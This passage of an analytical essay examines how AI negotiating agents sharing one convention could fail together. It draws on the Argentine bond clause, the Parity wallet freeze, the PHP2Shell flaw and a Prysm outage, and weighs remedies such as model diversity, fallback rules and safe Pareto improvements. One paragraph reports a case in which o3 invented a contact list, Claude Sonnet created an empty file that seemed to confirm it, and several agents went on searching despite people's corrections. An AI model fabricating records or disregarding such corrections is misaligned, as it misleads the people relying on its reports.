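The district court expected Argentina to ignore the order, so the court also bound anyone who helped process payments on the exchange bonds, according to *The Vultures vs. The Delinquent Sovereign* (2017). The dispute between Argentina and the holdouts therefore reached people who had no part in it. In June 2014, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent $539 million for the exchange bondholders to their trustee bank, but the bank couldn't pass the money on, and Argentina was in default again by the end of July. The exchange bondholders, who had accepted a large loss in return for reliable payments, waited almost two years, until a new government settled with the holdouts in 2016.

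Other governments whose bonds had similar clauses went on paying their creditors, partly because the courts kept the ruling narrow. Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition* explains that in August 2013 the appeals court said it was judging only Argentina's extraordinary conduct under this particular clause. The court also suspended the orders until the Supreme Court decided whether to take the case, which delayed the harm by about ten months.

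Soon afterwards, in August 2014, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause stating that equal rank does not oblige a government to make equal or proportional payments. New bonds began to include it, but bonds already on the market kept the old wording unless their holders agreed to a change.

The ruling could also make future negotiations fail. Suppose a government can afford to pay 30 cents on the dollar, and a creditor who refuses this gets nothing unless a court forces payment in full. Refusing yields more on average if the chance of full payment is above 30 per cent. A creditor who puts the chance at 10 per cent accepts the offer. If a ruling raises every creditor's estimate to 40 per cent, they all have reason to refuse at once. If too many do, the deal collapses and they may all get nothing. The trade body's 2014 reforms also addressed this,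 with a model clause that lets a large majority of creditors bind the rest.

### A library that anyone could delete

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers, and it can also run small programs called smart contracts. In 2017, the company Parity Technologies offered a smart contract that worked as a joint wallet and paid out only if several owners approved. Each wallet therefore enforced its owners' agreement about how to spend their money.

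Parity's newer wallets contained little code of their own and passed their instructions to one shared library on the blockchain. This made each new wallet cheaper to set up, according to a description on the digital marketplace OpenSea. HackerNoon explains that the library's address was fixed in every wallet, so a wallet couldn't switch to a different library.

The library was itself a smart contract that could have an owner, and Parity had never claimed ownership. On 6 November 2017, a user called devops199 claimed ownership and then used an owner's command to delete the library. All the wallets still pointed to the deleted library.

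Parity, quoted by Sophos, reported that the flaw affected 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, Ethereum's currency. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* valued the total at $162 million, and HackerNoon at about $154 million. Nobody stole the ether, but a wallet's owners could no longer make a payment even if they all agreed to it. AI negotiators could likewise reach a good deal and be unable to carry it out because the payment system both sides relied on was gone.

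The damage was limited to wallets that used this library, which were those created after 20 July (Fortune, 2017), but it affected all of them. The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry told Fortune that only a "hard fork" could reverse it, meaning a change to the blockchain that Ethereum's users would have to adopt together. People proposed hard forks, but the users disagreed and the money stayed frozen.

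A single command claiming ownership of the library could have prevented all this. In August, a user of GitHub, where Parity published its code, had advised the company to do so, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated the advice as a suggested enhancement and left it for a later routine update.

### A flaw under most of the web

By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a free programming language. A site's owner can install ready-made software written in PHP, such as WordPress, and rely on one group of developers to maintain the language for everyone.

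On 21 October 2026, those developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. In one, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-built data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. An attacker could use this to run their own commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit them. Each possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team needed consensus to choose one and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

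On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. The fix took another 71 days. The developers tried to keep the problem secret in the meantime, but Calif published a demonstration video by mistake (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Somebody had probably found the flaw already. Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

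Much of the disruption came from precautions. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and some Japanese banks went offline. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said on 22 October that none of the millions of attempts had yet succeeded.

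SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attacks had succeeded by about 26 October, but not on a mass scale. The monitoring company GreyNoise runs vulnerable decoy servers to attract attackers. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October, of which two succeeded, both by the same attacker.

Later reports are less reassuring. An attacker took over 25 firewalls in four countries, including three firewalls in a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Attackers also reached password data at a European government body (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). In late November, researchers disclosed another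 flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026). Even so, Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) reports that no WordPress site had been compromised by 30 October, although more than 22.6 million exposed PHP installations were potentially affected.

The fixes can't fully explain this, because many servers never got them. They cover only version 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a fix.

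Variety among the servers seems to have helped. The developer Lucas Luitjes worked through a published attack in *I want my Wednesday back* (2026). The attack needs four requests in a row to reach the same server process, and the attacker must know the exact build of PHP. Trying 50 common builds against 1,000 possible numbers of processes would take 50,000 attempts. At ten seconds each, that is nearly six days for a single website, and its owner would probably notice.

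The firewalls, by contrast, were all one vendor's product, so the attacker could find machines with the same version of PHP and write an attack specifically for that product. The attacker narrowed about 19,000 exposed firewalls to 240 matching ones, then took over 25. The contrast fits Luitjes's argument, though he warns that he is not a specialist in writing such attacks. Millions of servers had the same flaw because they shared PHP, but it was much easier to exploit on machines that also shared the same build and settings.

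### Why early warnings did not prevent the failures

People had raised the problem beforehand in all three cases. They then faced very different repairs.

| | Pari passu clause | Parity library | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2000 | August 2017 | 2024 |
| Main disruption | 2014 | November 2017 | October 2026 |
| Who had to act on the warning | Each government, in each new bond | Parity alone | PHP's developers, then each server's administrator |
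| Could a repair reach existing users? | Only if bondholders agreed | Yes, until the deletion | Yes, on supported versions |

The need to coordinate was part of what made the clause and PHP hard to fix, though Parity did not have this problem. A bond issuer that changed the wording alone would stand out, and some repairs to PHP would have required many other developers to change their own software. Groups that share a bargaining convention could face the same difficulty, since an agent that adopts a better rule before the others do may lose deals.

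Warnings look clearer after a failure, though, because investigators search for them and nobody counts the similar warnings that came to nothing. These cases are also well known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a shared standard fails.

### What carries over to AI negotiators

The bond clause is the closest parallel to a rule for dividing gains. It resembles the first of the five routes to common failure, an event that the convention doesn't cover, such as the tariff that suppliers and manufacturers treated differently. Everyone used the same wording without having to settle what it meant until a default made the answer valuable.

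AI agents may discover such ambiguities sooner. Suppose an awkward case comes up once in 100,000 deals. In a market with 100 deals a year, it would occur about once every 1,000 years, while agents making 50,000 deals a day would encounter it about every two days. They would probably find the flaw in a single deal and could fix it with little disruption. But this works only for cases that arise separately. If a tariff or a default affected all the deals at once, the agents would have no such early warning, and at that pace they would have 50,000 disrupted deals by the end of the first day.

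Renegotiation should also be easier. Argentina had to deal with many bondholders, whereas a buyer and a seller can rewrite a contract between two agents in seconds if both still want the deal. But they won't if one of them gains from the flaw. NML had no reason to help clarify a clause whose ambiguity was worth a lot of money to it. A new agreement also may not help if the agents' money moves through a system that can't reverse or redirect payments, just as it wouldn't have helped the owners of Parity's wallets.

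Courts can settle what a shared term means, and they can limit or delay the consequences, as the appeals court did for Argentina. Nobody had the power to do this for the Parity users. But courts are slow, and Custodio, in *Second Circuit Construes Pari Passu Clause in Argentine Bond Issuance*, describes the dispute as a ten-year litigation. It continued for more than three years after that. A court's interpretation can also spread the damage. Courts mostly deal with existing contracts, so if two agents never reach a deal because they interpret a convention differently, there is usually nothing to enforce. When the agents represent states, there may be no court that both sides accept.

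The PHP case suggests that agents with a common component are safer if they differ in other ways, which is part of the argument for independent implementations of one protocol. Owners who all install the same model with the same template are more like the owners of the firewalls. It is less clear how much varied instructions would protect agents, because the PHP attack had to match a server's build exactly, while a persuasive message might work on agents with very different instructions.

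## Is it better to have fewer failures if they come together?

Having fewer failures is usually better, even if they come together, when people can recover from many deals failing at once and the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of failed deals. If losing a thousand deals at once is far worse than losing them one by one, even a small risk of collapse can outweigh the benefit of a large drop in ordinary failures. A simple model gives a rough idea of how small that risk can be.

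### A thousand negotiations

In a hypothetical market with 1,000 negotiations a day, each negotiation fails independently with a probability of 5 per cent if there is no shared convention. On average, 50 fail each day, and the chance that more than 100 fail on any given day is less than one in a billion.

With a shared convention, each negotiation fails with probability 1 per cent. But on any day there is a probability *q* that the convention breaks, and then all 1,000 fail. If *q* is 1 per cent, the expected number of failures is

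0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 19.9.

So the convention prevents about 30 failures a day on average, in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

How large can *q* be before the convention stops being worthwhile? If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the break-even point is where the expected numbers are equal:

1,000*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 50, so *q* = 40/990, or about 4 per cent.

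Now let harm grow with the square of the number of failures, so that 1,000 failures are 400 times as bad as 50 instead of 20 times. The expected square is the square of the mean plus the variance. That is 2,500 + 47.5 = 2,547.5 without the convention and 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 while the convention works. When it breaks, the square is 1,000,000. The two sides are equal when

1,000,000*q* + 109.9(1 − *q*) = 2,547.5, so *q* is about 0.24 per cent.

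The same method works for other powers.

| Harm grows with the number of failures to the power | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 0.013% |

One reason to expect a power above 1 is that a factory that fails to agree with one supplier can turn to another, unless its talks with all of them failed at the same time. A power below 1 is also possible, because a thousand identical failures are easier to notice than fifty unrelated ones, one repair may fix them all, and a regulator can extend every deadline at once.

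The failure rate without the convention matters as much as *q*. In Liang and Xu's main set of supply negotiations, only 1.1 per cent ended without a deal. At that rate, a convention that prevented every ordinary failure would break even at only 1.1 per cent if harm is proportional, and at 0.013 per cent if it grows with the square. But the model leaves out delay, which lost those agents far more value than failed deals did. If a convention saved enough time to make each completed deal worth 5 per cent more, the break-even point under proportional harm would rise from 4.0 to 8.6 per cent.

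*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a simulated market. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the asset's true value more closely, unless the AI traders had all read the same misleading commentary.

### What an insurer would have to set aside

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that an insurer needs much more capital when losses vary more, even if the expected loss is the same. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for each of these negotiations that fails and wants enough money to cover all but the worst day in 200. Without the convention, it expects to pay $50 million a day and needs about $70 million available. With the convention, it expects to pay only $20 million a day but needs $1 billion.

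In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a fault further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers currently exclude such risks or limit cover to tens of millions of dollars.

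Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for a population of agents that suffer both independent failures and a common shock. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. As the population grows, independent failures average out but the common shock remains. In the model market, the worst 5 per cent of days average about 65 failures in 1,000 negotiations without the convention and about 210 with it. If the market grew to a million negotiations a day, the rate without the convention would fall from 6.5 to about 5 per cent, while the rate with it would stay near 21 per cent.

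### Whether a second attempt helps

The chance to try again can weaken the case for the convention, even though it makes any failure less serious.

Let each failed negotiation have one more attempt, with the same chance of failure as the first. Without the convention, 0.05² = 0.25 per cent of negotiations fail twice, which is 2.5 in 1,000. With a working convention, the figure is 0.1. If the convention breaks and nobody repairs it before the second attempt, all 1,000 fail again. Under proportional harm, the break-even point is then

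1,000*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 2.5, so *q* is about 0.24 per cent.

A second attempt cuts the tolerable risk from 4 per cent to a quarter of 1 per cent, because it fixes nearly all the ordinary failures and none of the shared ones. Squared harm gave the same figure by coincidence.

If somebody repairs the convention in time, only 10 of the 1,000 fail on the second attempt. The break-even *q* rises a hundredfold, to about 24 per cent. It is therefore important to compare how long a repair takes with how long the parties can wait. PyPI removed the false versions of LiteLLM on the day they appeared, but Argentina's exchange bondholders waited almost two years for their money.

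The calculation assumes that ordinary failures happen by chance, so a second attempt can succeed. But two agents with incompatible rules for dividing gains may fail again, which would make a shared convention more valuable than the calculation suggests.

### Banks that protect themselves in the same way

Nicholas Beale, David Rand and colleagues studied the same tension in banking in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank can lower its own risk of failure by spreading its money over several kinds of asset. But if every bank spreads its money in much the same way, whatever ruins one will ruin the rest.

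In a small example (the figures are not theirs), there are two banks and two assets. Each asset independently has a 4 per cent chance of a moderate fall and a 1 per cent chance of a severe one. Any fall ruins a bank that holds only that asset. A bank that holds half of each survives one moderate fall, but a severe fall in either asset or moderate falls in both will ruin it.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
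|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 5% | 2.15% |
| Both banks fail | 0.25% | 2.15% |

Each bank is safer with the mixed portfolio than with a specialised one, but both banks are more than eight times as likely to fail together. The system is better off with specialised banks if losing both at once is more than five times as bad as losing one.

Beale and colleagues also let harm grow with the number of failed banks raised to a power. When the power is 1, a regulator wants the same portfolios as the banks do. When it is higher, the regulator may prefer the banks to diversify differently from one another, even though this makes each bank less safe.

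Owners of negotiating agents are in the same position as the banks. If *q* is 1 per cent, adopting the convention cuts the failure rate of an owner's own deals from 5 per cent to 1.99 per cent. The owner has reason to adopt it at any *q* below 4 per cent, since the wider effects of a collapse fall mostly on others. If the harm to everyone grows with the square of the number of failures, then when *q* is between 0.24 and 4 per cent, adopting the convention is sensible for each owner but leaves the market as a whole worse off.

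Beale and colleagues' remedy is harder to apply to negotiators, though, because an agent with an unusual convention may not be able to agree with anyone, whereas a bank with an unusual portfolio can still do business with other banks.

### Splitting the agents between two conventions

Suppose half the agents use convention X and half use convention Y. Each convention breaks with probability 1 per cent, independently of the other, and pairs form at random. Half of all pairs are then mixed. Assume that a mixed pair can still reach a deal through some translation between the two, which works only if both conventions do. (This is generous. If X and Y were the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules from the warehouse example, a quarter of negotiations would break down every day.)

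If X breaks, the pairs that use only X fail, and so do the mixed pairs. Only the quarter of pairs that use Y on both sides can still agree, so three quarters of negotiations fail.

The split also raises the average loss. A pair with one convention loses its deal to a breakdown 1 per cent of the time. A mixed pair loses its deal if either side's convention breaks down, which happens 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent of the time. The average over all pairs is about 1.5 per cent, up from 1 per cent when everyone shares one convention. The chance of losing every deal falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of losing at least three quarters of them nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.99 per cent.

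It works much better if every agent can use either convention. All the negotiations then fail only when both conventions break, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.01 per cent. The next table compares the arrangements with *q* at 1 per cent.

| | Expected failures | Chance that all fail | Expected square of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convention | 50 | practically 0 | 2,550 |
| One convention | 19.9 | 1% | 10,100 |
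| Half the agents use each | 24.8 | 0.01% | 11,400 |
| Every agent can use either | 10.1 | 0.01% | 210 |

Splitting the agents between conventions is worse than sharing one, even under squared harm, and becomes better only if harm grows with a power above about 2.4. Mixed pairs cause the extra loss. If agents dealt only with others who used the same convention, the average loss would return to 1 per cent, and a single break would stop half the market instead of three quarters.

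The last row assumes that both agents in a pair notice the break and switch to the same alternative. If one switches and the other doesn't, a second convention won't save their deal.

### Causes that break both

The figure of 0.01 per cent also depends on the two conventions failing independently. Reliability engineers often handle shared causes by splitting a component's risk into a common part and a separate part. Let *β* be the share of each convention's risk that comes from causes that break both. Then

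P(both break) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* at 1 per cent, the result is 0.01 per cent if *β* is zero, 0.11 per cent if *β* is a tenth, and 0.50 per cent if *β* is a half. Even a small common part can make up most of the result, because it isn't squared. Under squared harm, the backup is better than no convention as long as *β* is below about 24 per cent.

Both conventions could fail at once because they rely on the same identity service, because neither covers a new tariff, or because one model misreads both sets of rules. If their failures were as correlated as the errors Chen measured in different models (about 0.4), both would fail at once about 0.4 per cent of the time. However, benchmark errors may be a poor guide to how conventions fail.

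Ross and colleagues measured how much variety helps among AI traders. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across models could not reduce it below 0.010, however many were combined, so about half of the variance was common to the models. Pairs of models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than pairs from different providers. The study covered only 21 pairs and one kind of task, but it gives little support to the idea that a backup model is independent if it comes from a second vendor.

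Even agents with nothing in common can fail together if they react to each other. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, each agent would do 0.15 units of harm on its own and adds a fraction *λ* of the average harm around it, so the average settles at 0.15/(1 − *λ*). If *λ* is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 under stress, average harm jumps from 0.17 to 0.375, even though the agents share no model, prompt or tool. Dividing the agents into separate groups helps, but halving the excess risk takes four times as many groups. Nagaraj and Lee assume, but don't show, that agents copy each other more under stress. But owners who pause their agents because other owners have paused theirs would behave this way, and a second convention would not stop them.

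### When there may be no second attempt

A company whose agent fails to buy office chairs can try again tomorrow, so it mainly loses a day. Armed states, or factions competing for control of a government, may not be able to try again after a failed negotiation. Torges considers the objection that AI systems in conflict could fight a limited war and then return to bargaining, and replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments may rule out any later bargain.

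Powerful actors may still have reason to share a convention if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten international crises, with the same failure rates as before and a 1 per cent chance that a shared convention breaks and all ten negotiations fail. The table shows the chance of disaster, depending on how many failures it takes to cause one.

| Failures needed for a disaster | No convention | Shared convention |
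|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 40% | 10.5% |
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If one failed negotiation between nuclear powers would be as bad as ten, the convention is much safer, and it remains the safer choice until the chance of its breaking reaches about 34 per cent. It helps in this case that the failures come together, because there are then fewer occasions on which anything fails. The convention becomes the more dangerous choice only if the world can survive a few failures but not many at once. That is plausible in some cases, since a government that would normally mediate in a neighbour's dispute may be unable to if its own talks have collapsed the same week.

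Irrecoverable harm also becomes more likely the more often the risk is repeated. A 1 per cent risk each year becomes a risk of about 39 per cent over 50 years. Gains in good years can offset a market's losses in a bad one, but they can't make up for a collapse from which nobody recovers.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and rollback can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Prevention means taking away an agent's ability to carry out the harmful act. The argument assumes that reviewers can't stop the act before it takes effect. Requiring a person's approval beforehand counts as prevention. In a negotiation, the irreversible act is usually a consequence of the failure, such as an attack, rather than the failure itself. A shared breakdown is therefore less dangerous if the agents can end talks but can't order an attack, however likely the convention is to break.

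### The numbers nobody has

Nobody has measured *q* for any convention that AI agents use in bargaining. Nagaraj and Lee call the probability of a common shock the "least estimable" of their quantities, because a population may have had one such shock in its history, or none. They recommend testing a range of assumed values instead of relying on one estimate.

The lack of a past collapse in the model market is weak evidence that *q* is low. An observer needs 73 days in a row without a collapse to rule out a *q* of 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out 0.24 per cent takes about 1,230 days, and ruling out 0.013 per cent, the break-even point when harm grows with the cube, takes about 63 years. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, which it won't if attackers learn or the models change every few months.

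The other inputs are not much better known. Experiments have measured deal rates in particular games, but not the share of failures that a convention would prevent in real markets. No one has estimated how harm grows with the number of failed negotiations, how much of the risk two conventions would share, or how often someone would repair a broken convention before the parties' deadlines passed.

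Some of the missing information would be fairly easy to collect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists figures that nobody tracks systematically, including the shares of deployed agents that depend on the same three model providers, the same cloud companies or the same tools. These shares would show how many negotiations one fault could reach, but not how likely the fault is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on whether agents with a common model or common tools fail together once deployed.

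## Can agents keep the agreement and avoid failing together?

Agents can keep most of the agreement and fail together less often if they share a rule for dividing gains but little else. This protects them from many faults in a model or program, but not from a fault in the rule itself. Guarding against a bad rule requires another remedy, such as a second rule to fall back on or an arrangement that reduces the losses from incompatible demands. Researchers have studied most of these remedies only in theory or outside bargaining.

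### Different models, one convention

Firms can follow the same written convention while using different models, and this seems to do little harm to agreement. Written conventions let rival companies' models play Hanabi with an unfamiliar bot, and the strongest models from three companies always reached a deal in mixed-model supply negotiations.

Using models from different companies gives less protection than it seems to, because those models share many errors. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that a group of agents needs deliberate variety in training, prompts and reasoning methods as well as providers. It adds that this variety may make individual agents less consistent or less efficient.

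Different models can also pass an error to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them that it wasn't real. Two negotiators on different models could both rely on a delivery record that one of them had made up.

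Varying the models also does nothing about faults in the software beneath them, such as the compromised version of LiteLLM.

### One protocol, several implementations

Separate teams can each write a program that follows the same protocol. The programs work together, but a programming mistake in one is usually absent from the others.

Ethereum, the blockchain on which Parity's wallets ran, uses this approach. Computers called validators take turns proposing blocks of transactions and vote on each other's blocks. Their owners can run any of several programs, called clients, including Prysm, Lighthouse and Teku.

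On 4 December 2025, nearly all the computers running Prysm became overloaded. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, they had received votes from computers that had probably fallen behind the rest of the network. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the blockchain, which takes a lot of computation, and some machines attempted this more than 700 times at once. Over about four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 turns (18.5 per cent) passed without a block, and voting participation fell as low as 75 per cent. Validators missed out on about 382 ether in rewards.

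The other clients kept working. Ethereum never stopped finalising blocks (making them permanent), as Data Always (2025) reports in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*. If more than a third of the network had run the faulty client, finalisation would have stopped for a time. With more than two thirds, the client could have finalised an invalid version of the blockchain.

Negotiators would benefit less from the same variety, because a negotiation needs both of its parties, while Ethereum can finalise blocks with two thirds of its validators. If 18.5 per cent of agents stopped responding, about 34 per cent of negotiations would stop, by the same calculation as for an outage at one provider.

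Variety can also shrink when owners switch clients. After the incident, the Prysm team warned that Lighthouse might now run more than 56 per cent of the network, uncomfortably close to two thirds. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* shows that the shift had been under way during 2025. In its sample of validators, Lighthouse's share rose from 26 to 39 per cent between January and December, while Prysm's fell from 28 to 15.

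Separately written programs can also share a weakness. In May 2023, both Prysm and Teku struggled with a flood of valid but outdated votes. Participation fell to 30.7 per cent, although Prysm ran only about a third of the network, and finalisation stopped for about 25 minutes on one day and nearly an hour on the next. Lighthouse kept running because it dropped the outdated votes. The Prysm team later judged that dropping them was the better choice on the day, but would have done harm if the network had split into rival versions.

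Independent implementations don't protect against an error in the specification, because every correct program will repeat it. Suppose a bargaining protocol treats a minute without a reply as a refusal. Ten teams could each implement it correctly, and during an outage all ten programs would record refusals that nobody had made.

Agents can also misunderstand each other when a specification is ambiguous. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026", which the buyer's agent reads as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent reads as 18 crates on 3 July. A format check won't catch this, because the message is correctly formatted. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms define such terms in their agreement, and that both agents state the terms back to each other before committing. Restating them only works if the agents spell out what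 they understood ("18 crates on 3 July") instead of copying the record. Testing the implementations against each other can also expose an ambiguity, unless every team has misread it in the same way.

### A second rule to fall back on

If the shared rule fails or is in doubt, agents can switch to a fallback convention, a second rule they have agreed to use in that case. In the model market, giving every agent two independent conventions made total collapse a hundred times less likely, but this calculation assumed that both agents in a pair would switch.

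If each agent independently has a 90 per cent chance of noticing that the first rule has failed, both will switch in 81 per cent of negotiations and only one will switch in 18 per cent. A signal that both agents can see, such as the protocol suspending the first rule after two failed rounds, would prevent most of these mismatches. Norm-adaptive policies, which try another norm before punishing a partner, can work without a signal, but a stubborn partner can exploit them.

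Neither party should be able to trigger the switch for its own benefit. In the warehouse example, A gets 50 units under Nash's rule and 66.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the fallback, A can gain 16.7 units by making Nash's rule appear to have failed. A fallback that is slightly worse than the normal rule for both sides would remove that incentive.

### Making incompatible demands less harmful

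Another approach is to reduce the damage when demands clash. In a *safe Pareto improvement*, the parties commit in advance to a substitute game with the same strategic structure as the original. Each outcome of the substitute is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding original outcome, and at least one is better for somebody. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

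In an example from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), two parties can each hold out or give way. The table shows the first party's payoff, then the second's.

| | Original game | Substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold out | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first holds out | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second holds out | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
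| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second party could also concede completely, which would pay the first party 8 and itself nothing. It would never do this in the original game, because simply giving way always pays it more. The substitute game makes use of this neglected option:

1. Each party announces whether it will hold out or give way. The announcements matter only because both parties have committed to act on them.
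2. If at least one party announces that it will give way, the second party concedes completely and the first pays it compensation. The compensation is 3 if only the first party held out, 5 if only the second did, and 4 if neither did.
3. If both announce that they will hold out, a lottery decides. With probability 5/12 they suffer the original clash, and otherwise both give way, so each gets −2 on average.

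The substitute game replaces every payoff *v* in the original game with 0.5*v* + 2.5, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In both games, holding out is the better choice only if the probability that the other party holds out is below one sixth. The parties can therefore accept the substitute without agreeing on who would have won. A party that expects the other to give way will reject a fixed deal of 4 each because it expects to get 5, but it can still get 5 in the substitute game.

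If the parties play both games the same way, clashes are as common as before but do less harm. This could limit the damage from a shared flaw even if nobody had foreseen its cause. For example, if a faulty update made every agent hold out, each would lose 2 instead of 9.

The parties can make safe Pareto improvements without paying each other. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), two countries that both claim a seaway can improve every outcome using only lotteries over what they could already do. But in randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common, and larger.

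*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) covers the special case in which one party threatens another. The threatened party gives its agent a *surrogate goal*, a second thing to protect that the party itself doesn't value. The agent responds to threats against the surrogate exactly as it would to threats against the real asset, but if the other party carries out a threat against the surrogate, the agent's owner loses nothing important. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't make the other party worse off, but the other party has to believe that the agent will respond this way.

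These schemes depend on agents playing the substitute game as they would have played the original, and language models might not. In the example, if each party originally holds out one time in six, the average payoff is 2.67. If the milder penalty led each to hold out half the time, the average in the substitute game would be 2.5, and both would have done better playing the original. Developers would need to test whether their models play both games the same way before relying on such a scheme.

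The parties must also coordinate on which improvement to adopt. A game often has several, some better for one side and some for the other, so choosing among them can be another bargaining problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer for agents that can read each other's code. Each agent's program specifies which renegotiated outcomes it would accept, and the agents move to one that both accept. Under certain assumptions, each party does best by choosing a program that guarantees it at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least, even if the parties never agreed on a particular improvement.

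Suppose two firms are dividing 100 units, and failure leads to a lawsuit that costs each of them 50. The worst efficient deal for either firm gives it nothing, so the guarantee raises each firm's minimum from a loss of 50 to zero. A buyer and a seller who would walk away if they failed to agree already have a minimum of zero, so the guarantee adds nothing for them. It is therefore more useful for avoiding wars and lawsuits than for saving ordinary sales. It also depends on each party expecting the other not to respond to its flexibility by becoming stricter.

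Finally, something has to enforce the commitments. If every pair of agents uses the same contract system, a fault in that system is a new way for them all to fail together, as happened with Parity's library.

### Staged updates and spaced deadlines

A gradual release catches common flaws but can miss rare ones. If 1 per cent of 50,000 daily negotiations use the new version for a week, that gives 3,500 trials. There is a 97 per cent chance that those trials will encounter a flaw that affects one negotiation in 1,000, but only a 30 per cent chance if the flaw affects one in 10,000.

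Missing the rarer flaw may not matter much if it occurs at random, since it would spoil about five negotiations a day. A flaw that does nothing until some event triggers it everywhere is more dangerous. Prysm's faulty code ran on Ethereum's test networks for a month without causing trouble because the trigger never occurred there. The Prysm team suggests adding misbehaving computers to tests at close to full scale. Developers could test bargaining agents by simulating a sudden tariff or a partner that stops replying.

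The repair was quick because the installed version of Prysm already contained another way to check votes. Owners only had to change a setting, which the team announced less than two hours after the trouble began. A bargaining agent could similarly keep its previous version installed.

Firms can also space out contract renewals to limit how many a single fault can stop. Suppose that 3,650 supply contracts all come up for renewal on 1 January, and that a fault stops every negotiation on one random day of the year. The firms have a 1 in 365 chance of missing all 3,650 renewals. If ten contracts come up each day instead, the fault stops ten. The average loss is ten renewals in both cases, but with spacing the firms can't miss all of them at once. The agents keep their convention and can reach agreement as easily as before. Spacing doesn't help with a fault that lasts for years, such as the ambiguity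 in the bond clause.

Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on how fast agents can act, and clearance periods in which an owner can cancel a deal before it takes effect. Suppose a flaw makes a firm's agents sign 50 bad deals an hour, and deals clear after six hours. An owner who notices after five hours can cancel all 250, but one who notices after ten hours can cancel only the last 300 of 500. These limits delay deals, and sellers may have to hold stock for sales that never go through.

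Clearance periods protect against bad deals but not missed ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest automatic circuit breakers, which slow or pause agents when too many act in the same way. A pause can cause missed deals, and it can stop many negotiations at once if many firms' systems respond to the same signal.

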